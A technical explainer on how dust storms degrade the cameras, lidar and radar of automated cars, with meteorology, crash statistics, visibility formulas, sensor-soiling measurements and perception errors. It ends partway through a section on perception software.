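# Autonomous vehicles in dust storms: how sensing fails, how a car can detect it, and handing control back to a driver

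## What happens on a road when a dust storm arrives?

A dust storm is wind-blown soil thick enough to cut visibility below about 1 km. On a fast road it can hide the vehicle ahead within seconds, and it causes fatal pile-ups both in deserts and among ploughed fields far from any desert. Automated cars steer and brake using cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Dust can block the light that cameras and lidar need. Many of these cars also rely on a human driver to take over when the system reaches its limits, but dust can block the driver's view too.

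### How the dust reaches the road

A haboob begins with a thunderstorm. Rain-cooled air drops out of the storm, hits the ground at 80 to 129 km/h and spreads in all directions, according to the Associated Press' *America gripped by towering haboobs as dust storms take Southwest by storm* (2025). The front edge of this outflow picks up loose soil and drives it forward as a wall that may be several miles wide and thousands of feet high. If the outflow sets off new thunderstorms, the wall can travel as far as 160 km. In Arizona, haboobs are most common early in the summer monsoon, before rain has dampened the soil, according to Reid, MacDonald and colleagues' *Communication Plan for Windblown Dust* (2015), written for the state's transportation department.

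The haboob that crossed Illinois on 16 May 2025 was unusually well measured. Lincoln (2025), in *The Midwest Dust Storm of 16 May 2025*, tracked it for the National Weather Service by satellite, radar and airport instruments. The wall of dust initially moved at about 97 km/h and had slowed to about 72 km/h when it reached the Chicago area. Official stations recorded visibility as low as 400 m, and people elsewhere reported almost none. Where visibility fell below a mile, it stayed that low for 15 to 72 minutes.

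A dust channel can form without a thunderstorm, when a weather front produces a strong difference in air pressure and wind blows hard across a patch of loose soil, carrying a narrow stream of dust across the road. Nearby hills can speed up the wind. Reid and colleagues describe these channels as too small and too brief for forecasters to predict or track well. In *Dust storms and dust channels*, written for the Arizona transportation department, Pacey (2017) explains that a driver can see a haboob from miles off and leave the highway, whereas a channel can engulf a car without warning. Forecasters do issue warnings for some channels, as the National Weather Service (2025) did in March 2025 for one near Hobbs, New Mexico, that was moving at 64 km/h with visibility near zero.

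A larger dust storm is not necessarily more dangerous to drive into. Reid and colleagues mention, only as anecdote, that haboobs reduce ground-level visibility less than dust raised by weather fronts does. Two haboobs that struck Phoenix in August 2026 reached the top category of a new severity scale, yet visibility fell no lower than 800 m, according to ABC News' *Unusually intense haboob dust storms strike Phoenix twice this week* (2026). Tong, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *How Many People Were Killed by Windblown Dust Events*, consider small events from fallow fields and dry lakebeds often more dangerous than large storms, because drivers have little time to respond and no agency warns them. An automated car that relied on official weather alerts would therefore receive warnings of most haboobs but miss many of these small events.

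In severe dust storms, visibility drops to near zero within minutes, according to SciJinks, an educational site of the US weather agency NOAA. A driver can lose visibility faster than that because the car is also moving into the dust. At 120 km/h, a car covers 33 m every second. If the air changes from clear to opaque over an assumed 100 m of road, the car crosses that stretch in three seconds when the dust is still, and in under two when a wall of dust is approaching at 97 km/h. A more gradual edge would give the driver more time, but drivers cannot easily tell which kind they are facing. After a pile-up in Kansas, a Weather Service meteorologist told Fortune (2025) that it is hard to judge from a distance how thick dust is.

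### Pile-ups and their toll

On 1 May 2023, a strong wind lifted soil from fields beside Interstate 55 in central Illinois. A Weather Service meteorologist explained in a George Mason University article that April had been dry and farmers had just tilled the land for planting. *You felt like you were in a war zone* (Bullington and Sheridan, 2023) reconstructs the morning from survivors' accounts. The sky was clear until shortly before 11 a.m., when a wall of dirt about 60 m high covered the road. One driver had grown up nearby and knew the dust clouds that blow off the fields in spring. She guessed it took her 30 seconds to realise this one was different. She slowed down and pulled onto the grass, where another car ran into hers.

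The crash killed eight people and involved 72 vehicles, according to the Illinois State Police (2023). Associated Press' *Death toll from Illinois dust storm crashes rises to 8* (2023) reports that at least 37 people went to hospital. Bullington and Sheridan give 84 vehicles, but 72 is the official count.

A pile-up on Interstate 25 south of Pueblo, Colorado, killed five people on 17 February 2026. It involved 29 passenger cars and seven semi trucks, according to KRDO's *5 dead, nearly 30 injured in crash* (2026). Colorado Politics' *Death in the dust* (2026) reports that gusts of roughly 100 to 130 km/h had crossed a group of recently drained reservoirs beside the road. Forecasters had warned of high winds well in advance, and the local fire chief had spent the morning cautioning residents about the day's risks, but she said afterwards that nobody had mentioned dust.

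The Pueblo crash began when a Ford Escape ran into the trailer of a pickup that was doing 24 to 32 km/h in a 120 km/h zone, according to the preliminary police findings in CBS News' *Colorado investigators say deadly I-25 pileup near Pueblo caused by rear-end crash*. The Escape came to rest across the left lane, a truck slowed behind it, and the vehicles that followed were caught in the blockage. Tong and colleagues describe a similar beginning to the deadliest US dust crash of 2007 to 2017, which killed seven people on Interstate 10 in New Mexico after the leading driver slowed down because visibility had dropped. Slowing down can be dangerous even though most people would call it careful, because the traffic behind may not have slowed yet. A car that responds to failing sensors by braking in its lane runs the same risk of being hit from behind.

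Nobody knows exactly how many people dust kills on US roads. Tong and colleagues merged a federal storm database with the federal record of fatal crashes, removed duplicates and checked doubtful cases against satellite images, land use and news reports. They counted 232 deaths from 2007 to 2017, or 21 a year. The official hazard statistics for the same years show about one a year. A small part of the gap exists because the official figure includes only "direct" deaths, for example from flying debris or an overturned vehicle, and leaves out collisions between drivers who could not see. Even with such collisions included, the storm database behind that figure has only about 3.5 dust deaths a year. Most of the missing deaths happened in crashes that the storm database does not list as dust events and that appear only in the federal crash record, which is compiled from police reports. The merged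 count is also imperfect, since it relies heavily on what police officers wrote about the weather. A later student study using the same method, *How Many People Were Killed by Dust Storms in the United States?*, gives 290 deaths from 2007 to 2021 in the crash records alone.

Arizona accounts for 28 of the 232 deaths, one fewer than California. Over a longer period, 1955 to 2011, dust storms on Arizona highways killed 157 people and injured 1,324. Reid and colleagues report 302 dust-related crashes on the state's stretch of Interstate 10 from 2001 to 2010, 13 of them fatal. That count is probably somewhat high because it also includes crashes under "severe crosswinds". Tong and colleagues cite 85 such crashes from 2010 to 2015 on the notorious stretch near Picacho Peak, between Phoenix and Tucson, more than half of them within a mile of a single milepost.

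However, dust is a factor in only 0.07% of US vehicle crashes. This rarity makes it hard for developers of automated cars to collect data on dust storms, because a test fleet making ordinary trips will seldom encounter one.

### Visibility in numbers

How far a person can see depends on their eyesight and on what they are looking at. Meteorologists instead use a physical quantity, the meteorological optical range, which the Met Office's *How we measure visibility* defines as the distance over which air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. This is roughly the farthest distance at which a person can make out an object against its background. From here on, "visibility" means the meteorological optical range in metres.

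The extinction coefficient, written α, is the rate at which air with particles in it weakens light per metre, by scattering it out of the beam and by absorbing it. Transmittance, T, is the share of light that gets through a stretch of air of length d. An exponential law connects them, as Leroy (2025), in *Meteorological Measurements*, sets out:

T = exp(−αd)

Each metre of dusty air removes the same fraction of the remaining light. By definition, T is 0.05 when d equals the visibility V, so αV = ln 20 ≈ 3 and α ≈ 3/V. The table applies this to four levels of visibility.

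| Visibility V | Extinction coefficient α | Light that gets through 50 m | Light that gets through 100 m | Light that gets through 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 per metre | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 400 m | 0.0075 per metre | 69% | 47% | 22% |
| 100 m | 0.03 per metre | 22% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50 m | 0.06 per metre | 5% | 0.25% | less than 0.001% |

When visibility drops to 1 km, the threshold for a dust storm, a driver can still clearly see a car 100 m ahead. When visibility drops to 50 m, only one four-hundredth of the light from that car reaches the driver. At 120 km/h, the driver would then have about a second and a half between first making out a stopped vehicle and hitting it. A lidar pulse crosses the dust twice, out and back, so it loses more light than the table shows.

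The formula assumes that the air is uniform, but it isn't at the edge of a dust storm. A car 300 m short of a dust wall is still in clear air, so an instrument on its roof would show excellent visibility. To detect the wall, the car has to measure the air ahead.

### Who has to act

Automated cars differ in what they leave to the driver. The usual scale, from the engineering association SAE International, runs from 0 to 5, and levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in whenever something goes wrong, whether or not the car gives a warning. In a Level 3 car, the system monitors the road, and the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no driver within the conditions it is built for and must bring itself to a safe stop if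 something fails.

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 110 km/h on a desert highway while its driver reads a message on the centre screen. There is a wall of dust across the road 600 m ahead.

The car's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which its makers designed the system to work. If this domain excludes visibility below 200 m, the car would leave it on entering the wall of dust, so the system should hand control to the driver before then. It does so with a takeover request, a signal (usually a sound with a light or a vibration) that the driver must resume driving.

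The time budget is the time the system gives the driver between this request and when it stops driving or reaches the hazard. If the request comes 600 m from the dust, the budget is about 20 seconds when the dust stands still and about 10 when it is a haboob approaching at 97 km/h. If the system does not recognise the wall as dust and reacts only when its sensors fail inside it, the car is already in the hazard and no time is left. The driver needs time to look up, understand the situation and begin to steer or brake deliberately. This takeover time has to fit inside the budget.

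If the driver does not respond, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. On a clear day, even stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on may be enough. In dust, with trucks approaching from behind, where the car stops matters much more.

At Levels 2 and 3, the final safeguard is a human driver. This makes sense when the automation fails for a reason that doesn't affect the driver, such as a software fault or faded lane markings that a person can still follow. Dust obscures the driver's view too, so a driver who takes over inside the cloud sees the road no better than the cameras did. Handing over before the car reaches the dust avoids this problem, provided that the system can recognise the dust from far enough away and that the driver, on looking up, understands that the brown haze ahead is about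 to cut visibility. A Level 4 car can't rely on a driver, but it must still find a safe place to stop using whatever its sensors can detect.

Few researchers have tested automated cars in real dust storms, and the national death counts do not separate automated cars from others. Most experiments on sensors in bad air used fog or smoke, and most studies of drivers taking back control used simulators, usually with a clear view of the road. If a sensor fails in fog, there is good reason to expect it to have trouble in dust too, but the distance at which the trouble begins may be quite different because fog droplets and soil grains differ in size and in how they scatter light.

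## How do cameras, lidar and radar fail in dust?

Cameras and lidar use light, while radar measures distance with radio waves. How strongly dust disturbs either signal depends largely on the size of the grains compared with the signal's wavelength. Grains as large as the wavelength or larger scatter and absorb the signal, while much smaller grains have little effect.

*A comprehensive benchmark analysis for sand dust image reconstruction* (2022) gives the radius of sand-dust particles as nearly 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), compared with 1 to 10 for fog droplets and 0.01 to 1 for haze. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a micrometre and most car lidars use 0.905 micrometres, so a typical grain is far larger than either wavelength. Car radar at 77 gigahertz (GHz) has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, more than 150 times the grain's radius. Airborne dust therefore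 hampers cameras and lidar badly but radar only a little. Dirt that settles on the sensors is a separate problem, which can also affect radar.

### Cameras

Dust spoils a camera image in two ways. The grains remove part of the light that comes from an object, and they also scatter sunlight or headlight beams into the lens from every point along the line of sight. This second effect, called airlight, lays a bright veil over the picture. Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, combine the two in a model of the brightness I that a camera records from an object at distance d. In simplified form:

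I = J · exp(−αd) + H · (1 − exp(−αd))

J is the light that leaves the object towards the camera, H is the brightness of the horizon, and α is the extinction coefficient. As distance increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows, until everything far away looks as bright as the horizon.

Suppose the horizon has a brightness of 100, a white car 90 and a black car 5, and visibility is 100 m. From 50 m away, the camera records 98 for the white car and 79 for the black one, so the difference between them shrinks from 85 to 19. From 100 m away, the black car differs from the dust behind it by about 5. From 200 m away, it differs by less than a quarter of a unit, which is smaller than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Software that boosts weak contrast can't recover a difference the camera didn't record.

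Bijelic and colleagues tested the model in a 30 m fog chamber in France, using panels that reflected 5%, 50% and 90% of the light. As the fog thickened, the 90% panel looked darker, the 5% panel looked brighter and the 50% panel hardly changed. They then placed a car with its high beams on at the far end. Visibility was 50 to 60 m, better than in some of their other trials, but the scattered light formed bright blobs so large that nobody could make out objects in front of the car or close to it. Dust scatters headlight beams too, so drivers who use high beams in a dust storm are likely to make it harder for the cameras of oncoming cars to see.

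Dust also turns the image yellow because it removes more of the blue, so the colour of brake lights, traffic signs and yellow lane markings can shift as their contrast fades. Haze and water absorb more red than green or blue, which leaves the image greenish or bluish, according to *Fast Dust Sand Image Enhancement Based on Color Correction* (2023). Methods that correct for haze therefore do not work well on dusty images.

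Researchers disagree about whether the fog model applies to dust. *A comprehensive benchmark analysis for sand dust image reconstruction* rejects it because dust particles are much larger than fog droplets. Buckel, Oksanen and Dietmueller (2023), in *RB-Dust*, accept it because dust and haze both scatter light. But the benchmark paper's replacement model is similar to the fog model. Light still fades with distance and dust density, and the main change is an added term for the colour cast. The calculation above should therefore give a fair idea of how brightness contrast fades, but would be a poor guide to colour.

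Few real images exist to answer this question. Buckel and colleagues knew of no earlier dataset that paired pictures of the same scene with and without dust. They hung a camera from a boom about 4 m above a field in Bavaria and drove a tractor underneath, pulling a disc harrow through very dry soil. They collected 200 images on three fields, always with wind below 5 km/h so that the dust would stay in view. A hose blew compressed air over the lens to keep it clean. The images therefore show the effect of airborne dust alone, in nearly still air, whereas a car in a storm also has to cope with a dirty lens and strong wind.

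### Gated and thermal cameras

A gated camera avoids much of the airlight by sending out a very short laser flash and opening its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back. In the fog-chamber tests by Bijelic and colleagues, the flash lasted 160 billionths of a second and the shutter opened after a delay of 90 billionths, which excluded light scattered back from the first 13.5 m of fog. The camera added together 2,000 exposures for each image. At a visibility of 30 to 40 m, it showed pedestrian dummies at the far end of the chamber, where a standard camera picked up only highly reflective objects such as a construction sign. The oncoming high beams had little effect on it because a filter blocked almost every wavelength except the laser's.

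The same principle should work in dust, but gating can only reject unwanted light. The laser flash still has to cross the dust twice, and eye-safety rules limit how bright it may be. Tests in a 30 m chamber are also weak evidence of whether gating would help detect a stopped truck 100 m ahead.

Thermal cameras record the heat radiation that people, tyres and engines give off, at wavelengths of roughly 10 micrometres. They need no external light, so headlight glare does not affect them. Their longer wavelength helps in haze, whose particles are much smaller than that wavelength. The advantage should be much weaker against dust grains with a radius of 25 micrometres, although it may return in finer dust. Only tests in dust could show how much a thermal camera would help on a road.

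### How lidar loses its target

The strength of a lidar echo follows from the lidar equation. Alavi, Illing and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather*, from the University of Bradford and the lidar maker Valeo, set it out in a form that becomes the following when the air is uniform:

P(r) = P₀ · (cτ/2) · (A · η · ξ(r) / r²) · β · exp(−2αr)

P(r) is the power that the sensor receives from something at distance r. The other terms are:

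- P₀, the power of the outgoing pulse.
- cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ the duration of the pulse. This is the depth of air from which scattered light can arrive at the same instant, about 0.75 m for a pulse of five billionths of a second.
- A, the area of the receiver, and η, the share of light that survives the sensor's own optics.
- ξ(r), the overlap between the laser beam and the receiver's field of view. It matters close to the car, where the two do not yet fully overlap.
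- r², which appears because the light coming back spreads out. At twice the distance, the receiver catches a quarter as much.
- β, a measure of how strongly the thing in the beam sends light back. A white car reflects about 80% of laser light and a black one about 4%.
- exp(−2αr), the loss in the air. The 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back.

In the equation, dust raises α, which weakens the echo from the car ahead. Dust also has its own β, so it sends back echoes that can falsely register as an object.

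Because of the exponential term, a stronger laser adds little range in dust. At a visibility of 100 m, doubling the power extends the range by less than 12 m. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) found that higher power settings increased range in fog but could overload the detector in clear air or light fog. A different laser wavelength may not help much either. The paper cites laboratory work in which fog and smoke weakened all wavelengths from 0.6 to 1.5 micrometres equally once visibility was below 500 m. Dust grains are larger, so they should behave in the same way.

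Phillips, Guenther and McAree made the most detailed measurements in actual dust for *When the Dust Settles* (2017). They exposed a commercial lidar to dust, recorded the shape of the returning pulses and found that the sensor behaved systematically and predictably. Dust began to affect the measurements when transmittance fell below 71–74%, though this threshold varied widely with conditions. When the lidar measured the dust instead of the target, it gave the distance to the leading edge of the cloud. It could still measure the distance to a target of low reflectivity at a transmittance of 6%. With a retroreflective target, which sends light straight back to its source as many road signs do, it worked down to 2%.

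As an example, the table converts each threshold into a distance at a visibility of 100 m, first with the usual α of 0.03 per metre and then with the higher value of 0.0488 that Alavi and colleagues calculated for dust at the same visibility.

| Transmittance | What happened to the lidar at this level | Distance at α = 0.03 | Distance at α = 0.0488 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | Dust began to affect measurements | 10 m | 6 m |
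| 6% | Limit for a target of low reflectivity | 94 m | 58 m |
| 2% | Limit for a retroreflective target | 130 m | 80 m |

These distances are illustrative. They assume that the thresholds refer to a single crossing of the dust, which is the usual meaning of transmittance. If the thresholds refer to the round trip, every distance in the table halves.

The two values of α differ partly because definitions of visibility differ. For fog with 100 m visibility, Alavi and colleagues give 0.0391, which corresponds to defining visibility as the distance at which 2% of the light is left, instead of 5%. The rest of the gap probably comes from their method, since they had to estimate the number of grains from the visibility and used a standard test dust instead of soil from a real storm.

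The table also leaves out the r² term. A threshold measured with a target at one distance does not apply to a target much farther away, whose echo is weaker even in clear air. We can restore the term using a second paper from the same group. In *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, Alavi, Illing and colleagues (2025) calculate that a Velodyne HDL-64E, a roof-mounted lidar common in research cars, can detect a white car at up to 240 m in clear air and a black one at up to about 60 m. With the same sensitivity and an α of 0.03, the lidar equation gives just over 50 m for the white car and about 26 m for the black one. The lidar would therefore lose the black car at little more than a quarter of the 94 m in the table.

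An older experiment supports the shorter distances. Ryde and Hillier (2009), in *Performance of laser and radar ranging devices in adverse environmental conditions*, generated dust of varying density in a controlled space and compared laser scanners with a radar, with mining machines in mind. They judged the lasers suitable for targets closer than 25 m as long as each metre of air let through more than 92–93% of the light. At that threshold, visibility is roughly 40 m, and only about 14% of the light is left after 25 m because the losses compound with each metre.

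The fog tests gave almost the same result as the dust experiment. When visibility was below 40 m, the four car lidars that Bijelic and colleagues tested had a maximum range of well under 25 m, even for a panel that reflected 90% of the light. The match may be partly luck, because the two experiments were ten years apart and used different sensors, one in dust and the other in fog. Still, it suggests that visibility in metres is a reasonable first guide to lidar range in either dust or fog, at least when it is thick.

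Ryde and Hillier's limit of 14% is much stricter than the 2% and 6% of Phillips and colleagues. This may be because an occasional correct measurement is easier to achieve than a dependable one. Or the lower figures may refer to the round trip, in which case 2% would be 14% each way.

Lidar can still work in dust too thick for a camera. In Australian mining tests that Mining Technology describes, lasers measured targets accurately even when video no longer showed them.

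### False echoes

Dust begins to produce false lidar points long before it hides a target completely. In the fog-chamber tests by Bijelic and colleagues, droplets close to the car produced a cloud of false points around the lidar sensor. In *A probabilistic model for simulating the effect of airborne dust*, Goodin, Durst and colleagues (2013) measured how often two types of lidar returned a point from the dust itself. The probability closely followed the dust's optical depth, which is α multiplied by the distance through the cloud, so false points become more common as the dust thickens.

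A single lidar pulse can return several echoes, for example one from the dust and a later one from a car behind it, and many lidars let the user choose which to keep. Dense dust near the sensor gives the strongest echo, so a lidar set to keep the strongest echo mostly shows the cloud. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) reports this from trials in dust stirred up by a vehicle, where keeping the last echo preserved more of the ground and other surfaces beyond the dust. This helps only when enough light gets through to produce a second echo. In the fog tests, the last echo reproduced the clear-air scene better than the strongest did, but it barely changed the maximum distance at which the lidars detected a bright panel.

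Since lidar detects the leading edge of a dust cloud, its false points can form a surface that looks solid, and a car may brake for it. In principle, the car could also use these points to locate where the dust begins. But the echo weakens with the square of the distance, so, all else equal, the edge of a cloud returns an echo a hundred times weaker at 100 m than at 10 m. Phillips and colleagues likewise found the effects of dust less evident in the far field. A lidar may therefore show the edge of a cloud clearly only when the car has almost reached it.

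Manufacturers can reduce a lidar's false echoes by giving up some range. Bijelic and colleagues tested two versions of a lidar made by Ibeo, one of which the company had adapted for combine harvesters with a modified lens and a tinted cover. The harvester version produced fewer false points in fog, but its specified range was 120 m for bright targets and 30 m for dark ones, compared with 200 m and 50 m for the standard version. The shorter range may suit a harvester moving at walking pace, but a car on a highway needs the longer one.

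### Simulated cars in simulated dust

In *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather*, Alavi and colleagues built the lidar equation into a driving simulator to predict how many laser points a car ahead would return in different weather. They modelled a Valeo Scala 2 lidar with a white car 23 m in front of it. The results matched published fog-chamber measurements well and did not contradict published rain measurements. In the simulation, the lidar began to lose points from the car at a higher visibility in dust than in fog. They found no real dust experiment to compare this with, and they describe the result as a prediction.

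*Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions* repeats the test with a black car. In simulated fog, the lidar received no points from the black car at 23 m once visibility fell below 140 m. In simulated dust, the points again began to disappear at higher visibilities than in fog. The lidar detected the white car much better. When visibility is just under 140 m, a driver could easily see a black car at 23 m that this lidar would miss.

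The simulation's model of dust is somewhat uncertain. How much light a dust cloud blocks depends on the sizes of its grains, which vary with the soil the storm has crossed. The strength of the false echoes is even less certain. For fog, the group calculated that droplets send back about a hundred times more light than the only earlier formula it found would predict, and its dust model uses the same kind of calculation.

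The same paper estimates how fast a car could drive and still stop for a stationary vehicle that its lidar detects late, for example at the end of a traffic jam. The scenario is set in fog and assumes braking at 10 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one. At a visibility of 50 m, the car could drive at up to 66 km/h on a dry road and 33 km/h on a wet one without hitting a black car. At a visibility of 1,000 m or more, it could drive at 95 km/h on a dry motorway, the highest speed for which regulators had approved a Level 3 car. On a wet motorway, it could not avoid hitting a black car above 55 km/h in some of the harsher weather conditions. Alavi and colleagues conclude that manufacturers may not need to switch the automation off completely in bad weather, as they do now.

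These speeds seem too high for dry roads. A car braking at 10 m/s² from 66 km/h needs 17 m to stop, and in such fog the lidar equation puts the black car's detection range at about 16 m. That leaves no time for the software to recognise the car or for the brakes to build up force. The wet-road figure of 33 km/h is hard to reproduce, because halving the braking force should lower the safe speed only to about 47 km/h. Safe speeds would probably be lower in dust than in fog of the same visibility, because dust weakens the laser more in the group's model.

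### Radar

Engineers measure radar losses in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB halves the signal's power, 10 dB leaves a tenth of it and 20 dB leaves a hundredth.

Ryde and Hillier's experiment is the most direct evidence on radar in dust. Their millimetre-wave radar was relatively unaffected when dust cut visibility to 10 m. At that visibility, only 0.25% of visible light gets through 20 m of air. Radar also held up better than lidar in smoke. In *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) drove a robot through smoke-filled tunnels. The lidar data gradually worsened on one route and stopped arriving on another, while the radar still provided a usable position.

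Dust should affect radar less than rain with similar visibility does, because dust grains are much smaller than raindrops and water absorbs radio waves. Even heavy rain of 25 mm an hour weakens a 77 GHz radar signal by only about 10 dB per kilometre, compared with about 35 dB for lidar, according to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021). By the exponential law, dust with a visibility of 100 m would weaken a lidar signal by about 130 dB per kilometre.

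Theory predicts very small radar losses in dust. *Impact of Weather Conditions on 5G Communication Channel under Connected Vehicles Framework* (2021) gives a formula in which the main part of the loss per kilometre rises in proportion to radio frequency and grain radius, and falls as visibility improves. The loss also depends on how moist the grains are.

Measurements on communication links suggest that such formulas can greatly underestimate signal loss. *Analysis of airborne dust effects on terrestrialmicrowave propagation in arid area* found that losses at 14 and 21 GHz during real dust storms were about ten times as high as models predicted. *Sand and dust storm attenuation prediction using visibility* followed two links in Khartoum for a year and recorded signal levels that varied by 40 dB, from −42 to −82 dB. Humidity clearly contributed to this variation.

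A car radar's signal travels a much shorter path. If, pessimistically, dust caused the whole 40 dB loss and the link was 5 km long, the loss was 8 dB per kilometre at 22 GHz. At 77 GHz it would be about 28 dB per kilometre if loss grows in proportion to frequency. A radar signal would then lose 5.6 dB travelling to a vehicle 100 m away and back. This would shorten the radar's range by about a quarter, a small reduction compared with lidar's in thick dust.

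Radar's weakness is that it provides little detail. Stanislas and Peynot (2015), in *Characterisation of the Delphi Electronically Scanning Radar for Robotics Applications*, examined a mass-market car radar in clear air. It could track at most 64 objects, and it returned a single central point for each, with a distance, direction and speed but no size. The manufacturer specified its direction as accurate to about half a degree, or 1.5 m to either side at the radar's maximum range of 174 m, which is enough to make a vehicle in the lane hard to distinguish from one on the shoulder. A stopped car and a metal post at the roadside may each appear as a single stationary point. Newer radars resolve more detail, but they still do not detect painted lane markings or the colour of a traffic light.

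Ryde and Hillier reached a similar conclusion about a more capable radar. It located a mining truck to within 0.3 m, but they considered it unfit for the task because it wasn't accurate enough, produced stray echoes and scanned slowly. In a dust storm, a car with only radar might detect something large standing ahead but be unable to tell whether it blocks the lane. Radar is also of little use for detecting the dust cloud itself, because its signal passes through dust almost undisturbed.

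### Dirt on the sensors

After a storm passes and the air clears, dirt stays on a sensor until something removes it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists mud, dirt and insects on the outer surface as problems for every type of sensor because they create blind spots or weaken the signal.

The effect of dirt on a camera lens depends on where it sits. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes tests in which a blocked patch of lens did not necessarily reduce object detection much unless it covered the objects. Mud that blocks the view of the lane ahead could hide a stopped car, even though the same patch might do no harm over the sky.

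A lidar sends and receives its pulses through the same window, so a film of dirt weakens them twice. *AVD* (2026), which describes a remotely operated wheelchair, compares dirt on the window with dust in the air for objects 0.1 to 1 m away. A thin film on the window lowered the lidar's average performance to 76.6% of the clear-air level, while fine airborne dust lowered it only to 92.6%. Loss in the air grows with distance but loss at the window doesn't, so on a highway, over 50 m of thick dust, the airborne dust would matter far more than the film.

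Radar works well through dry dust on its cover but poorly through wet mud. *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* (2025), by researchers from Halmstad University and Volvo Cars, measured the difference by sending radar signals of 76 to 81 GHz through a 4 mm plastic plate covered with standard test dust, water or mixtures of the two. Three grams of dry dust on an area of 7 by 5 cm weakened the signal by at most 3 dB, and the researchers thought such a thick layer was unlikely to form on the upright cover of a real car's radar. Mud made from the same amount of dust and 1.5 ml of water weakened the signal by 10 to more than 20 dB, depending on the type of dust and the thickness of the layer. A thick layer of water alone weakened it by more than 20 dB.

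These losses are for one pass through the cover, and the radar signal passes through it twice. A radar echo also weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. A one-way loss of 6 dB therefore halves the range. The same rule gives the other values in this table.

| One-way loss at the cover | Example from the measurements | Detection range left |
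|---|---|---|
| 3 dB | Thick layer of dry dust | 71% |
| 6 dB | | 50% |
| 10 dB | Lower end for wet mud | 32% |
| 20 dB | Thick wet mud or water | 10% |

According to the paper's conclusion, dry dust reduces range by 10%, but the paper's formula gives a 29% reduction for a loss of 3 dB.

The researchers also placed a muddy plate in front of a working radar and simulated a target 30 m away. Wet mud made from fine dust weakened the echo by 16.5 dB in total. The loss fell to 10.9 dB after the mud had dried for five minutes in an oven at 42 °C, and to 7 dB after ten minutes. By the same rule, the radar would have kept 39% of its range with wet mud and 67% after ten minutes of drying.

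How badly a dust storm affects a car's sensors therefore depends a good deal on whether it also rains. Dust channels on dry, windy days should leave little on the radar's cover that interferes with its signal. Haboobs come from thunderstorms, so rain may follow the dust and turn a harmless layer into mud. The radar could then lose much of its range while the camera and lidar are still recovering.

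Carmakers can fit systems that clean the sensors. *Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation* (2023) describes washers followed by a blast of air, small wipers, and electrical devices that shake off or displace the remaining droplets. A sensor window is so much smaller than a windscreen that a single insect can matter. A car up to Level 3 can alert its driver to the dirt, but a Level 4 car has to clean the sensor itself while driving. In the study's trials, dirt was sprayed or shot onto a lidar window and then washed off. The type of dirt affected the result most, followed by its concentration and how dry it was. In a storm, new dust would keep arriving during the wash, and moisture makes it more likely to stick.

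## What does perception software make of dusty data?

Perception software turns a car's sensor measurements into a list of nearby objects with their positions, sizes and speeds. A lidar typically supplies ten scans a second. Each scan is a cloud of points, and each point has a position and an intensity (the strength of the echo). The software that plans the car's path usually works from the object list, not the raw data. If the list includes an object that isn't there or omits one that is, the car steers and brakes as if the list were correct.

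### From points and pixels to objects

*Autoware in Construction*, published in October 2026, describes how engineers adapted Autoware, an open-source driving system, to a large dump truck. The software first cleans the points from each lidar and merges them into one cloud. It then separates the ground from everything above it, removes dust and searches the remaining points for objects.

Dust hangs above the road, so the ground-separation step groups it with cars and pedestrians. *FugSeg* (2026), which presents a new method for this step, treats a "non-ground" label for dust as a success. The label is correct, but the dust remains among the points that the car searches for obstacles.

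In camera images, a neural network draws a box around each object it finds and assigns a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Developers set the minimum score for adding a box to the object list.

### Phantoms and missed vehicles

Dust can make perception software report an obstacle where there is only dust, or miss a real vehicle. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes the first error in a tunnel, where dust looked like a wall in the lidar data and the robot's software treated it as an obstacle. On a highway, a false obstacle can make a car brake hard in front of fast traffic, and a missed vehicle can lead to a crash at full speed.

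Reducing the number of missed vehicles tends to increase the number of false detections, and vice versa, because a faint vehicle and a dense swirl of dust can produce similar data. Suppose a detector gives a stopped truck a score of 0.4 and a swirl of dust 0.5. A minimum score of 0.3 would keep both, while 0.6 would reject both. No minimum keeps the truck and rejects the dust, so only better data or a better detector would help.

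Researchers use precision, the share of reported objects that are correct, to measure false detections, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports, to measure missed ones. In *XWOD*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used type of camera detector on road photographs taken in extreme weather. In haze, sand and dust, its precision was 39% and its recall 35%, compared with about 62% for both in heavy rain. In fog, its precision was 66% and its recall only 22%. The detector's main error in fog was missing objects, but in dust it also made many false detections.

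These figures probably rest on only about 120 test images of haze, sand and dust. The labels also left out heavily obscured silhouettes, so a detector lost no points for missing such a vehicle and would have been marked wrong for finding it.

Lidar detectors make both errors too. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LiDARDustX*, recorded dust in Chinese mines and quarries with six lidars on a truck. They examined 100 scans with detection errors and attributed 40 phantoms and 27 missed objects to dust. Dust raised by vehicles and natural dust had different effects, but the paper's text and table contradict each other about which dust had which effect. It is therefore unclear whether wind-blown dust, as in a storm, mainly hides vehicles or mainly distorts the direction they appear to face.

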